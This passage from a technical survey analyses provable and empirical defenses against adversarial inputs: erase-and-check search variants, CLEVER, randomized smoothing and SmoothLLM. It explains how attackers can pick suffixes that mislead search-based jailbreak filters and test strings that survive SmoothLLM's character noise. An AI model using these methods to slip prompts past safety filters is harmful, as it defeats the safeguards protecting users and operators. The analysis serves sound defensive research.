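With the token fully present (m = 1), the harmful score is 0.2 and the filter labels the prompt safe. With the token erased (m = 0), the score is 0.9 and the filter flags the prompt. As m decreases from 1, the score first falls to about 0.05 near m = 0.7, then rises. If GradEC starts with m close to 1, lowering m slightly reduces the score, so the gradient pushes m back up to 1. At every iteration, GradEC rounds m to 1, rebuilds the attacked prompt and accepts it.

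The starting point matters in this example because the harmful score keeps rising as m falls from 0.5 to 0. But a different suffix can produce a different curve, and an attacker who knows the starting point can look for a suffix that makes the search get stuck there. No property of the filter rules this out. The scores of actual texts fix the curve only where every switch is 0 or 1, and the network may respond to a half-erased token in any way. Lei and colleagues make a related criticism of gradient-based attacks on text, which use the slope at the current text to estimate the effect of replacing a word. The slope describes only very small changes, and replacing or erasing a whole word is a large change.

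Rounding can also undo a successful search. Suppose an attacker adds two tokens and GradEC lowers both switches to 0.6, where the scaled prompt's harmful score peaks at 0.9. The gradient is zero at the peak, so the switches stay there. But 0.6 rounds to 1, so GradEC rebuilds the attacked prompt with both tokens in it, and the filter labels it safe.

Searches over tokens have missed known solutions. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested two attack methods on GPT-2, using cases that a brute-force search had already solved. The better method solved 11% of them, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Those methods are old and the task was different, but the result shows that a failed search is weak evidence that no solution exists.

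### Why more computation restores the proof only for RandEC

RandEC chooses which remainders to check without using the filter's scores, so the attacker can't influence the choice. Each additional remainder in the sample raises the worst-case guarantee by the same amount. At a sampling ratio of one, RandEC checks every remainder and is identical to the certified procedure.

GreedyEC and GradEC choose what to check next using scores that the attacker's tokens affect. More iterations extend the search, but the attacker may already have misdirected it. On a 36-token prompt, GreedyEC runs out of tokens after checking at most 666 of the nearly 69 billion texts that erasing tokens could produce. GradEC has no such limit, but once it settles where the gradient is zero, further iterations only produce the same text. More iterations raised both variants' detection rates in Kumar and colleagues' test,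 but the adversarial suffixes it used were not designed to mislead the search.

A defender can use a search and keep the certificate by running the search in addition to the certified checks. Erase-and-check rejects a prompt if any check flags it, so extra checks cannot lower the detection rate. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the defender could run all 21 certified checks and then run GreedyEC on any prompt that passes. GreedyEC might catch some attacks outside the threat model, but the combined defense would take longer to run and raise more false alarms on harmless prompts.

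## Replacing a proved bound by a sampled estimate

RandEC takes a random sample from a finite list of texts, so anyone can calculate how often the sample includes the original request. Many certificates for image classifiers depend instead on a single number, such as how steeply the class scores can change near an image. When the exact number takes too long to compute, designers may estimate it from random samples. The kind of number they estimate determines whether any guarantee remains.

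### Estimating the steepest slope

An image classifier gives every class a score and chooses the class with the highest one. The margin is the lead of the chosen class over a rival. Suppose the margin shrinks by at most L for each unit of distance between the original image and the altered one. An attacker then can't close the gap without moving the image at least this far:

safe radius = margin / L

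L is a local Lipschitz bound, equal to the steepest slope of the margin anywhere in a ball of radius R around the image, so the certificate can't extend beyond R. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the safe radii computed for each class.

If the margin is 2 and the steepest slope, L, is 4, the safe radius is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues describe computing L as intractable for general neural networks, but measuring the slope at a single point is easy. A designer could measure it at many random points and use the largest value. No sampled slope can exceed L, so the estimated radius is never smaller than the proved one and is usually larger. If the steepest sampled slope is 2.5, the estimated radius is 0.8, and an attack at a distance of 0.6 might succeed despite being within it. Overestimating L would be less harmful, since it only makes the radius too small.

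Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to correct for the slopes that sampling misses. They first prove the bound above, including for networks with ReLU units. Their robustness score, CLEVER, then replaces L with an estimate:

1. Draw 1,024 random points in the ball and record the steepest slope among them.
2. Repeat this for 500 batches.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 recorded slopes.
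4. Divide the margin by the fitted upper end. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a limiting distribution, it must belong to one of three families. Weng and colleagues use the reverse Weibull family because the slopes have a finite maximum. The fitted upper end can lie above every sampled slope, so CLEVER doesn't always make the unsafe error of underestimating the maximum, but the method doesn't rule that error out.

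A statistical test found the recorded slopes compatible with a reverse Weibull distribution for close to 100% of images, but this is evidence only about the sampled slopes. If the margin is much steeper in a billionth of the ball, 512,000 random points have about a 0.05% chance of hitting that region, so the fit will usually look as good as it would without the region.

The high dimension of large images makes this worse. Weng and colleagues set the radius R to 5. In a ball of that radius with the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image, only about one in three million uniformly drawn points lies within 4.9995 of the center. Yet their strongest attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, needed average distances of only 0.29 to 0.63, depending on the target class. CLEVER therefore measures slopes almost entirely at points much farther from the original image than the adversarial images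 are.

Weng and colleagues also compared the score with these attacks. If an attack finds an adversarial image at a distance smaller than the score, the score is not a valid lower bound for that image. This happened for at most 4% of images on two ImageNet classifiers, MobileNet and ResNet-50. On Inception-v3 it happened for 15% to 25%, although the score exceeded the attack distance by a fairly small amount. These percentages are minimums, because a stronger attack could reveal more errors. The score did much worse on one small CIFAR-10 network, where it averaged 0.599 against the runner-up class, while the attack needed an average distance of only 0.262.

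### When the sampled slopes are zero

Goodfellow's *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) states the main objection in its title, and its abstract adds that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Its example puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round every pixel value up to the next of 255 evenly spaced steps. An 8-bit image passes through unchanged, so the network is as easy to attack as before. But the staircase is flat between steps, so the slope at a random point is zero. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

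The proof behind CLEVER does not cover functions that jump, such as staircase functions, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which the proof allows. A designer can make the chance of sampling a point on a ramp as small as they like by narrowing the ramps.

The same failure can also happen by accident. A computer may round a saturated unit's gradient to zero, and CLEVER can't detect this. A user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

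Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They intend CLEVER for designers who know how their network processes an image and can therefore work around a staircase. They apply the staircase to the image but ignore it when computing the gradient, a technique that *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had introduced for attacking such defenses. They tested this on 100 ImageNet images with two transformations that mask gradients. The masking no longer raised the score, which averaged 0.142 against the runner-up class for the plain network, 0.102 with fewer color levels and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

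This answers the staircase example if the user knows the staircase is there, and Goodfellow had already allowed that such an answer might be possible. The estimate is still not a bound. Its link to the proof is also weaker, because the proof requires the steepest slope of the complete, defended network, while the revised method samples slopes that ignore part of the defense. The reply also derives a second version of the score from how sharply the margin curves, but it again estimates the maximum curvature by sampling.

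Users can easily mistake an estimated radius for a proved one. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library for testing models, introduces CLEVER as an estimate of a lower bound. It then says that any change smaller than this value leaves the class unchanged, but only the exact bound guarantees this. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) more carefully describes CLEVER as a way to estimate the local Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients.

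### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also relies on random samples, but its certificates have a known error rate. It starts from any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give to the noisy image. Cohen and colleagues prove that if this class has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, then g gives the same answer for every image within the Euclidean distance

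R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier f that loses the most votes when the image moves by a distance r. This worst case turns out to have a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the movement. The probability of the top class then falls from p to

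Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. Every other classifier does at least as well, so the theorem needs no assumption about f. Nor can anyone prove a larger radius from p alone.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure guesses the top class from 100 noisy copies of the input and then classifies 100,000 new copies. It uses the votes for the guessed class to compute a lower confidence bound, which exceeds the true p in at most 0.1% of runs. If the bound is above one half, the procedure uses it in place of p in the formula. Otherwise, it abstains.

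Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being false because of sampling error. A test of 500 images would therefore produce at most 0.5 false certificates on average. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct class for 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. A change of size 1 could alter a single pixel by 255 levels or 1,000 pixels by eight levels each.

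CLEVER has no such error rate because L is a maximum, whereas p is an average. Unusual outputs of f on one noisy copy in a billion can change p by at most a billionth, so a sample of votes gives a valid bound on p for any classifier. But a region that contains a billionth of the ball can raise the maximum slope by any amount, and no number of sampled slopes can rule this out.

Erase-and-check also depends on a maximum, because one flagged text is enough to reject a prompt. RandEC can sample the texts and still have a lower bound because there are finitely many of them, unlike the points in a ball.

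The certificate applies to g, which is defined by exact probabilities, but a deployed system has to predict from a vote over a limited number of copies. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker may find a change within the certified radius that brings the top two classes close to a tie. The system would then abstain often, although g still gives the right answer. Even on ordinary ImageNet images, their prediction procedure abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% of the time with 10,000.

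### What fewer noisy copies cost

Suppose that f gives all n noisy copies the same class. With an allowed error of 0.001, the lower confidence bound on p is then 0.001^(1/n), because a class with exactly that probability would win all n votes 0.1% of the time. For σ = 0.5, the formula gives these radii:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5012 | 0.0015 |
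| 100 | 0.9333 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

All five certificates are equally trustworthy, since each is false at most 0.1% of the time. Using fewer copies reduces only the radius. The standard 100,000 copies require a hundred times as much computation as 1,000 but increase the radius by only about 50%. With nine copies, the bound is 0.46 even if the vote is unanimous, so the procedure must abstain.

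Skipping the confidence bound and putting the observed share of votes straight into the formula is unsafe. A unanimous vote would give an infinite radius, even from a single copy. Less extreme votes can also overstate the radius. Suppose the top class has a true probability of 60%, which supports a radius of 0.13. In about 4.6% of runs with ten copies, at least nine will vote for that class. The formula then gives a radius of at least 0.64, about five times too large. If f has a flat decision boundary, an attack just beyond 0.13 succeeds.

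Using fewer samples therefore gives a smaller radius if the designer keeps the confidence bound, but dropping the bound sacrifices soundness. For their own method, Cohen and colleagues decided against a more efficient technique for estimating how a classifier responds to noise because it seemed to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

Designers can also certify a larger radius by openly weakening the guarantee. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) certifies only that the prediction will either stay the same or become visibly uncertain. On CIFAR-10, this allowed radii up to 20.93% larger.

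### Stopping early without losing the proof

A fixed number of copies is often wasteful. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) gives an example where ten copies are enough to see that an image can't be certified, so the other 99,990 add nothing. If 100,000 copies are instead slightly too few, the procedure can't draw more and test again, because the first test has already used up the allowed error of 0.1%.

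Checking the confidence bound repeatedly and stopping as soon as it is high enough is an unsound shortcut, because each check is another chance for a lucky run of samples to produce a false certificate. Twenty checks with an error probability of 0.1% each could have a combined error probability of up to 2%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new interval for p after every copy and guarantees that, in at least 99.9% of runs, all of the intervals contain the true p. The procedure can therefore stop at any point, including one chosen because the result looks good.

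Voráček describes two ways to build one. The first updates the interval only when the number of copies reaches a power of two, and divides the allowed error among these checks. The check at 2^k copies gets a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), so the first check gets a half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. The shares never add up to more than one, however long the sampling continues.

This reduces the certified radius only slightly. The check at 131,072 copies gets 1/306 of the allowed error. If the vote is unanimous and σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.86, compared with 1.94 for a single test that uses all of the allowed error on the same number of copies.

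The second construction uses an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of p, a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next noisy copy will get the top class. The odds are fair if that value is the true one. In a fair game, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 0.1%, so if the gambler reaches $1,000, the procedure rules out that value of p. The values that remain form the interval. The gambler splits each bet according to the votes so far, so a wrong value of p tends to make the gambler rich quickly. The same bets work for every value, so the procedure needs to play the game only once.

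Voráček tested both methods on CIFAR-10 by checking whether an image could be certified at a given radius. The table gives the average number of noisy copies each method needed for an answer, along with the average for an earlier method that tries a few fixed sample sizes in turn and splits the allowed error evenly among them.

| Radius | Betting | Powers of two | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
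| 0.5 | 531 | 635 | 1,976 |
| 1.25 | 2,169 | 2,557 | 3,593 |
| 2 | 2,130 | 2,670 | 4,623 |

The betting method thus needed between 0.5% and 2.2% of the standard 100,000 copies, with the same bound on false certificates. It needed fewer because certifying a fixed radius only requires showing that p lies above a threshold, which takes few copies if p is far from it. Finding the largest possible radius for each image still requires a precise estimate of p, and narrowing the interval to a width of 0.01 took about 200,000 copies with either method.

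### Rounding errors

Even a carefully implemented certificate usually contains an unintended approximation. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds almost every result, so a computed radius can be slightly larger than the true one.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, built an attack that exploits this gap. It finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary and moves the image that way by the certified radius. It then tries thousands of neighboring points, changing each pixel value to one of the closest values the computer can represent. The attack succeeds if one of these points changes the class and its computed distance from the original image is within the certified radius.

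The simplest target is a linear classifier, for which a short formula gives the exact safe radius. The attack should never succeed within that radius, but it did on about half of the randomly generated classifiers with many inputs. On classifiers trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, it succeeded for up to 23.24% of images. One image had a certified radius of 333.6087764918925, and the attack changed its class at a slightly smaller distance, 333.6087764918924.

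Part of this success comes from rounding in measuring the distance. When Jin and colleagues required the distance to be provably within the radius, the success rates fell to about 5% for the random classifiers and at most 0.16% for the digits. The attack also worked on neural network verifiers under the looser measurement. For one ordinary network, they found adversarial versions of 9,671 digits, and the verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of those digits at the distance where the attack had succeeded.

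A difference in the thirteenth decimal place gives an attacker no practical advantage, but the error depends on the model and can be much larger, because it grows with the number of operations and the size of the values. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is therefore not a sound repair. Jin and colleagues could construct a linear classifier that fails even 0.1 inside its computed radius. They instead use interval arithmetic, in which the computer replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the success rate against the random linear classifiers to zero.

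Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, but Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce this result. They suggest two reasons. The attack seems to have counted a simple majority of noisy votes for the wrong class as a success, without a confidence bound to show that the smoothed classifier g's prediction had changed. It also tried many candidates per image, so some could win the vote by luck, which is the same mistake as checking a confidence bound repeatedly, but in the attacker's favor.

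The reported figures fit this explanation. At the highest noise level, the attack's success rate fell from 21.11% with 100 noisy copies to 4.79% with 10,000. At the lowest noise level, it fell from 0.24% to 0.05%, which is a single image. Using more copies reduces the effect of chance on the vote, but it doesn't reduce rounding errors. It also tends to increase the certified radius, which should have made the attack easier.

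Voráček and Hein show that rounding can make a smoothing certificate false. Their example classifier takes a single number x, subtracts 210/255, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result is exactly x. With exact arithmetic it would always return class 1. On a computer, the two operations can lose the last digits of x, unless x is itself the rounded sum of 210/255 and some noise. Practically all of the 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 therefore get class 1, and the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around that input. The input 0 is within this radius, at a distance of 0.82, but 46% of its noisy copies get class 1, so the smoothed classifier returns class 0.

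Voráček and Hein also constructed an image classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at radius 3, although each image has an adversarial version within distance 1. They warn that a dishonest company could build such a classifier into its product to pass an official robustness test if it knew the test images. They found no sign of the problem in ordinary trained networks.

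Their repair avoids adding noise to the image in floating-point arithmetic. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the procedure can round each noisy value to a whole number too. It calculates the probability of every possible result to high precision in advance, then uses random integers to draw the noisy values directly. There is still a tiny chance of drawing a wrong value, but the procedure can detect such cases and count them against the certificate.

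On CIFAR-10, this took 9.87 seconds per image instead of 9.82 when the procedure reused the same noise for all images, and 31.70 seconds when it drew new noise for each one. Reusing noise leaves each certificate valid, but several may fail together. The share of images certified at each radius barely changed. For the classifier built around 210/255, the certified radius fell from 1.9 to 0.6, so it no longer reaches the point at 0.

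## SmoothLLM and guarantees that assume something about the attack

Randomized smoothing can certify an image without assuming anything about the attack except how much it changes the image. SmoothLLM also uses noisy copies of the input and a majority vote, but to protect chatbots. Its formula for the probability of a successful defense assumes that the attack string is fragile, but the attacker chooses the string, so the defender can't ensure that it is.

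### How the vote works

SmoothLLM handles each prompt in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly alter a fraction q of the characters in each. The noise may replace scattered characters, replace a block of neighboring ones or insert new ones.
2. Run the chatbot on every copy.
3. Have a judge, such as a second model or a search for certain phrases, label each response harmful or harmless.
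4. If more than half of the responses are harmful, return one of those. Otherwise, return a harmless one.

Because SmoothLLM never refuses a request itself, it relies on the chatbot's safety training to do so once the noise has broken the attack string.

The defense worked well against existing GCG strings. Without it, they succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2. *SmoothLLM* reports that scattered replacements and more than six copies reduced both rates to below 1%. The paper also tests an attack designed against the defense. Random character changes provide no gradient, so this attack optimizes its strings against a substitute that applies the noise to tokens, then tries them on the real defense. These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings, but that may only be because the substitute approximated the real defense poorly.

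The noise also makes the chatbot less useful. With 20 copies and 5% of characters altered, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. To avoid this loss, *SmoothLLM* suggests a variant that answers the original prompt unless every copy produces a harmful response. As described, this would let an attack through whenever it works on the original prompt and fails on at least one copy. But the variant's reported robustness is about the same as the original method's, so the description may be incomplete. Either way, the formula for SmoothLLM doesn't cover the variant.

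### The formula and its assumption

Let α be the probability that the noise disables the attack in a single copy. The defense succeeds if at least half of the copies produce harmless responses, which happens with probability

Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

With ten copies, the defense succeeds 99% of the time if α is 0.8, 62% if it is 0.5 and 15% if it is 0.3. Extra copies help only if α is high enough. At α = 0.3, doubling the copies to 20 reduces the defense's success rate from 15% to 5%, because a larger vote more reliably goes the attacker's way.

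To calculate α, *SmoothLLM* assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if k or more characters of the string change and works otherwise. α is then the probability that the noise changes at least k characters of the string. Suppose the prompt has m characters, s of them in the attack string, and the noise selects M characters in total. The probability that exactly i of these lie in the string is

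C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M).

Adding up these probabilities from i = k upward gives α, apart from a small correction for random replacements that equal the original character. *SmoothLLM* prints C(M, i) in place of C(s, i). This must be a misprint, since it would make α almost zero in the paper's examples.

The table applies the formula to the average GCG prompt for Llama 2, which has 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. SmoothLLM uses ten copies and selects 10% of the characters, or 16, in each.

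| Changes needed to disable the string (k) | Chance of disabling it in one copy (α) | Chance that the defense succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 78% | 99% |
| 10 | 39% | 34% |
| 12 | 9% | about 0.1% |

If the attacker finds a string that tolerates eleven changed characters instead of seven, the guarantee falls from 99% to almost nothing. The defender can alter more characters, but this also makes ordinary prompts harder to read.

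In randomized smoothing, the corresponding probability describes how the defender's classifier responds to noise around the original image, so the defender can measure it before any attack. α instead describes how the chatbot responds to noise around the attacked prompt, which the defender hasn't seen. The defender can measure k on known attack strings, but the next attacker may use a string with a different k.

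The definition of k-unstable also keeps the request fixed and covers only changes to the attack string, although SmoothLLM alters characters throughout the prompt. The proof therefore treats noise in the request as if it made no difference. That noise might help the defense by garbling the request, or hurt it by making the request harder for the chatbot to recognize as harmful.

*SmoothLLM* calls the assumption a simplification and uses the formula mainly to choose N and q, which is a sensible use. But the paper also calls the result a certificate, even though the guarantee covers only strings already known to be fragile.

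### Fitting the assumption to known attacks

Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured how often attack strings still work after a given number of character changes. The success rate falls steeply at first and then levels off above zero, so no value of k separates strings that work from strings that fail. They therefore propose a weaker condition, "(k, ε)-unstable": once at least k characters have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. This gives

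α ≥ (1 − ε) × (probability that the noise hits at least k characters of the string).

Setting ε to zero brings back the original assumption. To choose k and ε, Kumarappan and Mehrotra fit a curve to the measured success rates. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, the success rate after i changes is roughly

0.292 × e^(−0.376 i) + 0.013.

In their example, an organization accepts ε = 0.05, and the curve drops below this level at k = 6. For a prompt of 240 characters with a 100-character attack string and 10% noise, α is then at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives a chance of successful defense above 99.99%.

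However, the condition applies to each string separately, while the curve is an average over strings for 500 harmful requests. Suppose 5% of the strings always work under any amount of noise and the other 95% always fail. The average success rate is 5%, so the fit gives ε = 0.05, and the formula still puts the chance of stopping an attack above 99.99%. But the resilient strings get past the vote every time, so the defense stops only 95% of attacks. An attacker who first tests strings against random changes can submit only the resilient ones, and the defense then stops none of them.

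Some combinations of attack and noise don't allow a useful guarantee even on average. When the noise replaces a block of neighboring characters, the fitted curve for GCG levels off at a success rate of 0.043. Reaching ε = 0.05 takes k = 28, but SmoothLLM alters only 24 characters in this example, so the theorem no longer applies. Strings from PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, lose their effect more slowly, and their success rate levels off at a higher value. If that value is above ε, no k is large enough.

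A new attack may have a completely different curve. Kumarappan and Mehrotra state that users must refit the curve for each model and attack, and their threat model excludes attackers who adapt their strings to the noisy copies. Their revised assumption describes known attacks more accurately than the original, but it provides no guarantee against a string designed to survive the noise.

### What happens when the attack has no fragile string

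Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check in an August 2026 audit of six defenses against fluent jailbreak prompts. They collected 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit and GitHub, and ran them on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down what each defense assumes and what should happen if the assumption fails. They expected SmoothLLM's vote to match the undefended model's behavior, because changing one character in ten doesn't change the meaning of a role-play scenario.

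Two of the other defenses also use altered copies and a vote. Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt, for instance by paraphrasing, summarizing or translating it. Self-denoised smoothing masks some of the tokens, 30% in this test, and has the same model fill the gaps. Neither has a certificate against jailbreaks. Self-denoised smoothing has certificates only for classifying texts in which an attacker has replaced some words.

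The audit contains 13,800 records. Of these, 6,000 come from a monitor for longer conversations, which was tested against different attacks, and 3,000 come from a perplexity filter, which rejects text with unusual wording. SmoothLLM accounts for 600, one for each prompt on each model. The table gives attack success rates for the five defenses tested on the same 100 prompts.

| Defense | Mean of six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four |
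|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.33% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.17% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.16% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.66% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.53% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so a defense could only improve the results for Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Averaging over all six models makes any improvement look small.

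The measurements in the last column also appear to be noisy. Erase-and-check and the perplexity filter can only reject prompts, so they can't make a model comply with a prompt it would have refused. Yet the attack success rate rose from 0% to 11% on DeepSeek-R1 with erase-and-check, and from 0% to 5% on Gemma 4 with the perplexity filter. These increases must come from chance or from the test setup. The mean success rate rose by less than two points with SmoothLLM, so it is weak evidence that SmoothLLM does harm.

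The same problem may hide a benefit of erase-and-check. On Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, attacks succeeded an average of 31.5% of the time with erase-and-check, compared with 40% with no defense. The mean over all six models barely changed because attack success rose on three of the other four, which a filter can't cause. With 200 conversations in each group, the drop on Phi-4 and Granite 4.1 could also be due to chance.

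Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM is harder to dismiss. Pratap and colleagues report a p-value of about 0.03, but they made 30 comparisons and didn't correct for this. They suggest that the noise preserves the attack's meaning but disrupts the wording that triggers a refusal. This is plausible, since SmoothLLM depends on the model's own refusals, but they didn't test it.

The audit's prompts have no short attack string to remove or alter, so they lie outside the threat models of SmoothLLM and erase-and-check, and the audit doesn't refute either defense's theorem. The prompts are also old and in public circulation, and nobody adapted them to the defenses. An attacker who adapted them might succeed more often, particularly on the four models that refused everything.

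### A certificate for detectors that allows any replacement

Chen and colleagues prove a guarantee for noisy copies of text without assuming that the attack is fragile. They certify a safety filter, which they call a detector, rather than the chatbot's response. The attacker may replace up to d tokens with any other tokens.

In the simplest version, the defender hides each token behind a mask symbol with probability β, independently of the others. Let p_A be the share of masked copies of the original harmful request that the detector flags. After the attacker replaces d tokens, there are two cases:

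- With probability β^d, the mask hides every replaced token. The masked copy is then the same as it would have been without the attack, so the detector gives the same answer.
- With probability 1 − β^d, at least one replaced token is visible. In the worst case, the detector flags none of these copies.

Copies in the second case contribute at most 1 − β^d to p_A. The rest of p_A comes from copies that the attack doesn't affect, so the share of flagged copies after the attack is at least

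p_A − (1 − β^d).

Suppose the mask hides 90% of the tokens (β = 0.9) and the detector flags 95% of the masked copies. The bound is 0.85 for one replaced token, 0.76 for two, 0.68 for three, 0.61 for four, 0.54 for five and 0.48 for six. If the detector rejects prompts by majority vote, it still rejects this request after any replacement of up to five tokens. The defender can estimate p_A from the clean request, and the argument doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the tokens.

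Such numbers are rarely possible for real requests. Chen and colleagues estimated that they would have to hide about three tokens, on average, before a test request lost its harmful meaning. With β = 0.9, 73% of copies hide all three tokens, so a detector that responds to meaning can flag at most the other 27%. Hiding fewer tokens makes the request easier to recognize but weakens the bound. With β = 0.1, the bound can't exceed 0.1 for one replaced token or 0.01 for two, even if the detector flags every copy of the original.

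Chen and colleagues therefore used β = 0.1 with a very low threshold. Their detector rejects a prompt if it flags at least 0.0046% of the copies, or about one in 22,000. They chose this threshold using harmless prompts from one benchmark, so the false-alarm rate on other prompts is uncertain. A deployed system would need about 65,000 copies to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one at that rate. In six configurations they checked, raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average certified radius to zero.

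At the low threshold, a detector based on GPT-4o was certified for an average of 2.02 replaced tokens per request with noise that replaces tokens at random, and 2.00 with noise that masks them. These radii are close to the largest that makes sense for such short requests, since replacing about three tokens can remove the harmful meaning. But they cover only replacements within a prompt of fixed length, so they don't certify the detector against a 20-token suffix.

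Chen and colleagues also attacked chatbots protected by SmoothLLM, using 20-token suffixes and a stronger version of GCG. Vicuna still refused 62% of 50 harmful requests, Llama 3 refused 64% and Llama 2 refused 68%. These are upper bounds on robustness, which Chen and colleagues regard as loose. The percentages can't be combined with the 2.02-token figure to give a range for the true robustness, because that figure applies to detectors facing a few replacements rather than chatbots facing long suffixes.

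Applying SmoothLLM's character noise to the detectors gives a closer comparison. Without assuming that attacks are fragile, the certificate covers an average of 3.84 replaced characters for GPT-4o and 2.25 to 3.24 for three smaller models. The average GCG string in the SmoothLLM experiments has about 95 characters, so SmoothLLM's guarantee against such strings comes almost entirely from the assumption that they are fragile.

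### A larger radius that the proof does not support

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger certified radii. The method keeps a fixed share of the user's tokens in each copy, hides the rest and takes a majority vote. It never hides the system prompt or the chat template, which the attacker can't change. It also fine-tunes the model to recognize harmful requests from incomplete text. When each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, the paper reports an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens on prompts attacked with GCG.

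The assumptions are similar to those of Chen and colleagues. The theorem allows any base classifier and any choice of replacement tokens, so it doesn't depend on attacks being fragile. The threat model also mentions insertions and deletions, but the proof compares the two prompts position by position and covers only replacements.

The problem lies in the algebra. Let ρ be the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens, and let the margin be the share of votes for the winning label minus the share for the other. In the worst case, the attack takes 1 − ρ of the votes from the winner and gives them to the other label. The proof therefore correctly requires

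margin > 2(1 − ρ) = 2 − 2ρ.

But the theorem states the condition as margin > 1 − 2ρ, which is easier to satisfy than the condition in the proof and isn't sound. Suppose the model refuses every copy of the original prompt, so the margin is 1, but complies whenever it sees one particular token. If an attacker puts that token into the prompt and each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, 70% of the copies contain it, and compliance wins the vote by 70 to 30. The theorem requires a margin of only 0.4, so it would certify this prompt against one changed token. The condition in the proof requires a margin of 1.4, which is impossible.

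The table compares the median radii that Cheng and colleagues report with the largest radius the proof allows even with a unanimous vote.

| Share of tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest radius the proof allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 |
| 20% | 24 | 3 |
| 30% | 21 | 1 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 8 | 0 |

The incorrect condition doesn't fully explain the reported figures either. With 70% of the tokens kept and 100,000 sampled copies, it would allow a radius of at most seven, about half the reported average of 14.6.

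Keeping fewer tokens would make a valid certificate possible, but it makes the model less useful. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, falls from 67.9% with 70% of the tokens kept to 56.1% with 30% and 34.2% with 10%. Cheng and colleagues report that, with 70% of the tokens kept, their defense reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%. That result doesn't depend on the theorem, but it measures only empirical robustness.

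## What adaptive attacks found in defenses that had passed earlier tests

A low attack success rate, like the 1.2% that Cheng and colleagues report for GCG, can rise sharply once someone designs an attack for that defense. Nobody seems to have published such an attack on RandEC, GreedyEC or GradEC, so the evidence about them is indirect. The closest cases are randomized ensembles, random transformations and diffusion purification, which are image defenses that borrow an idea from a theorem or a certified method but have no certificate. Unlike RandEC, none of these is a cut-down version of a certified procedure. Most of the other defenses that researchers have broken are not related to any provable method.

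### Randomized ensembles

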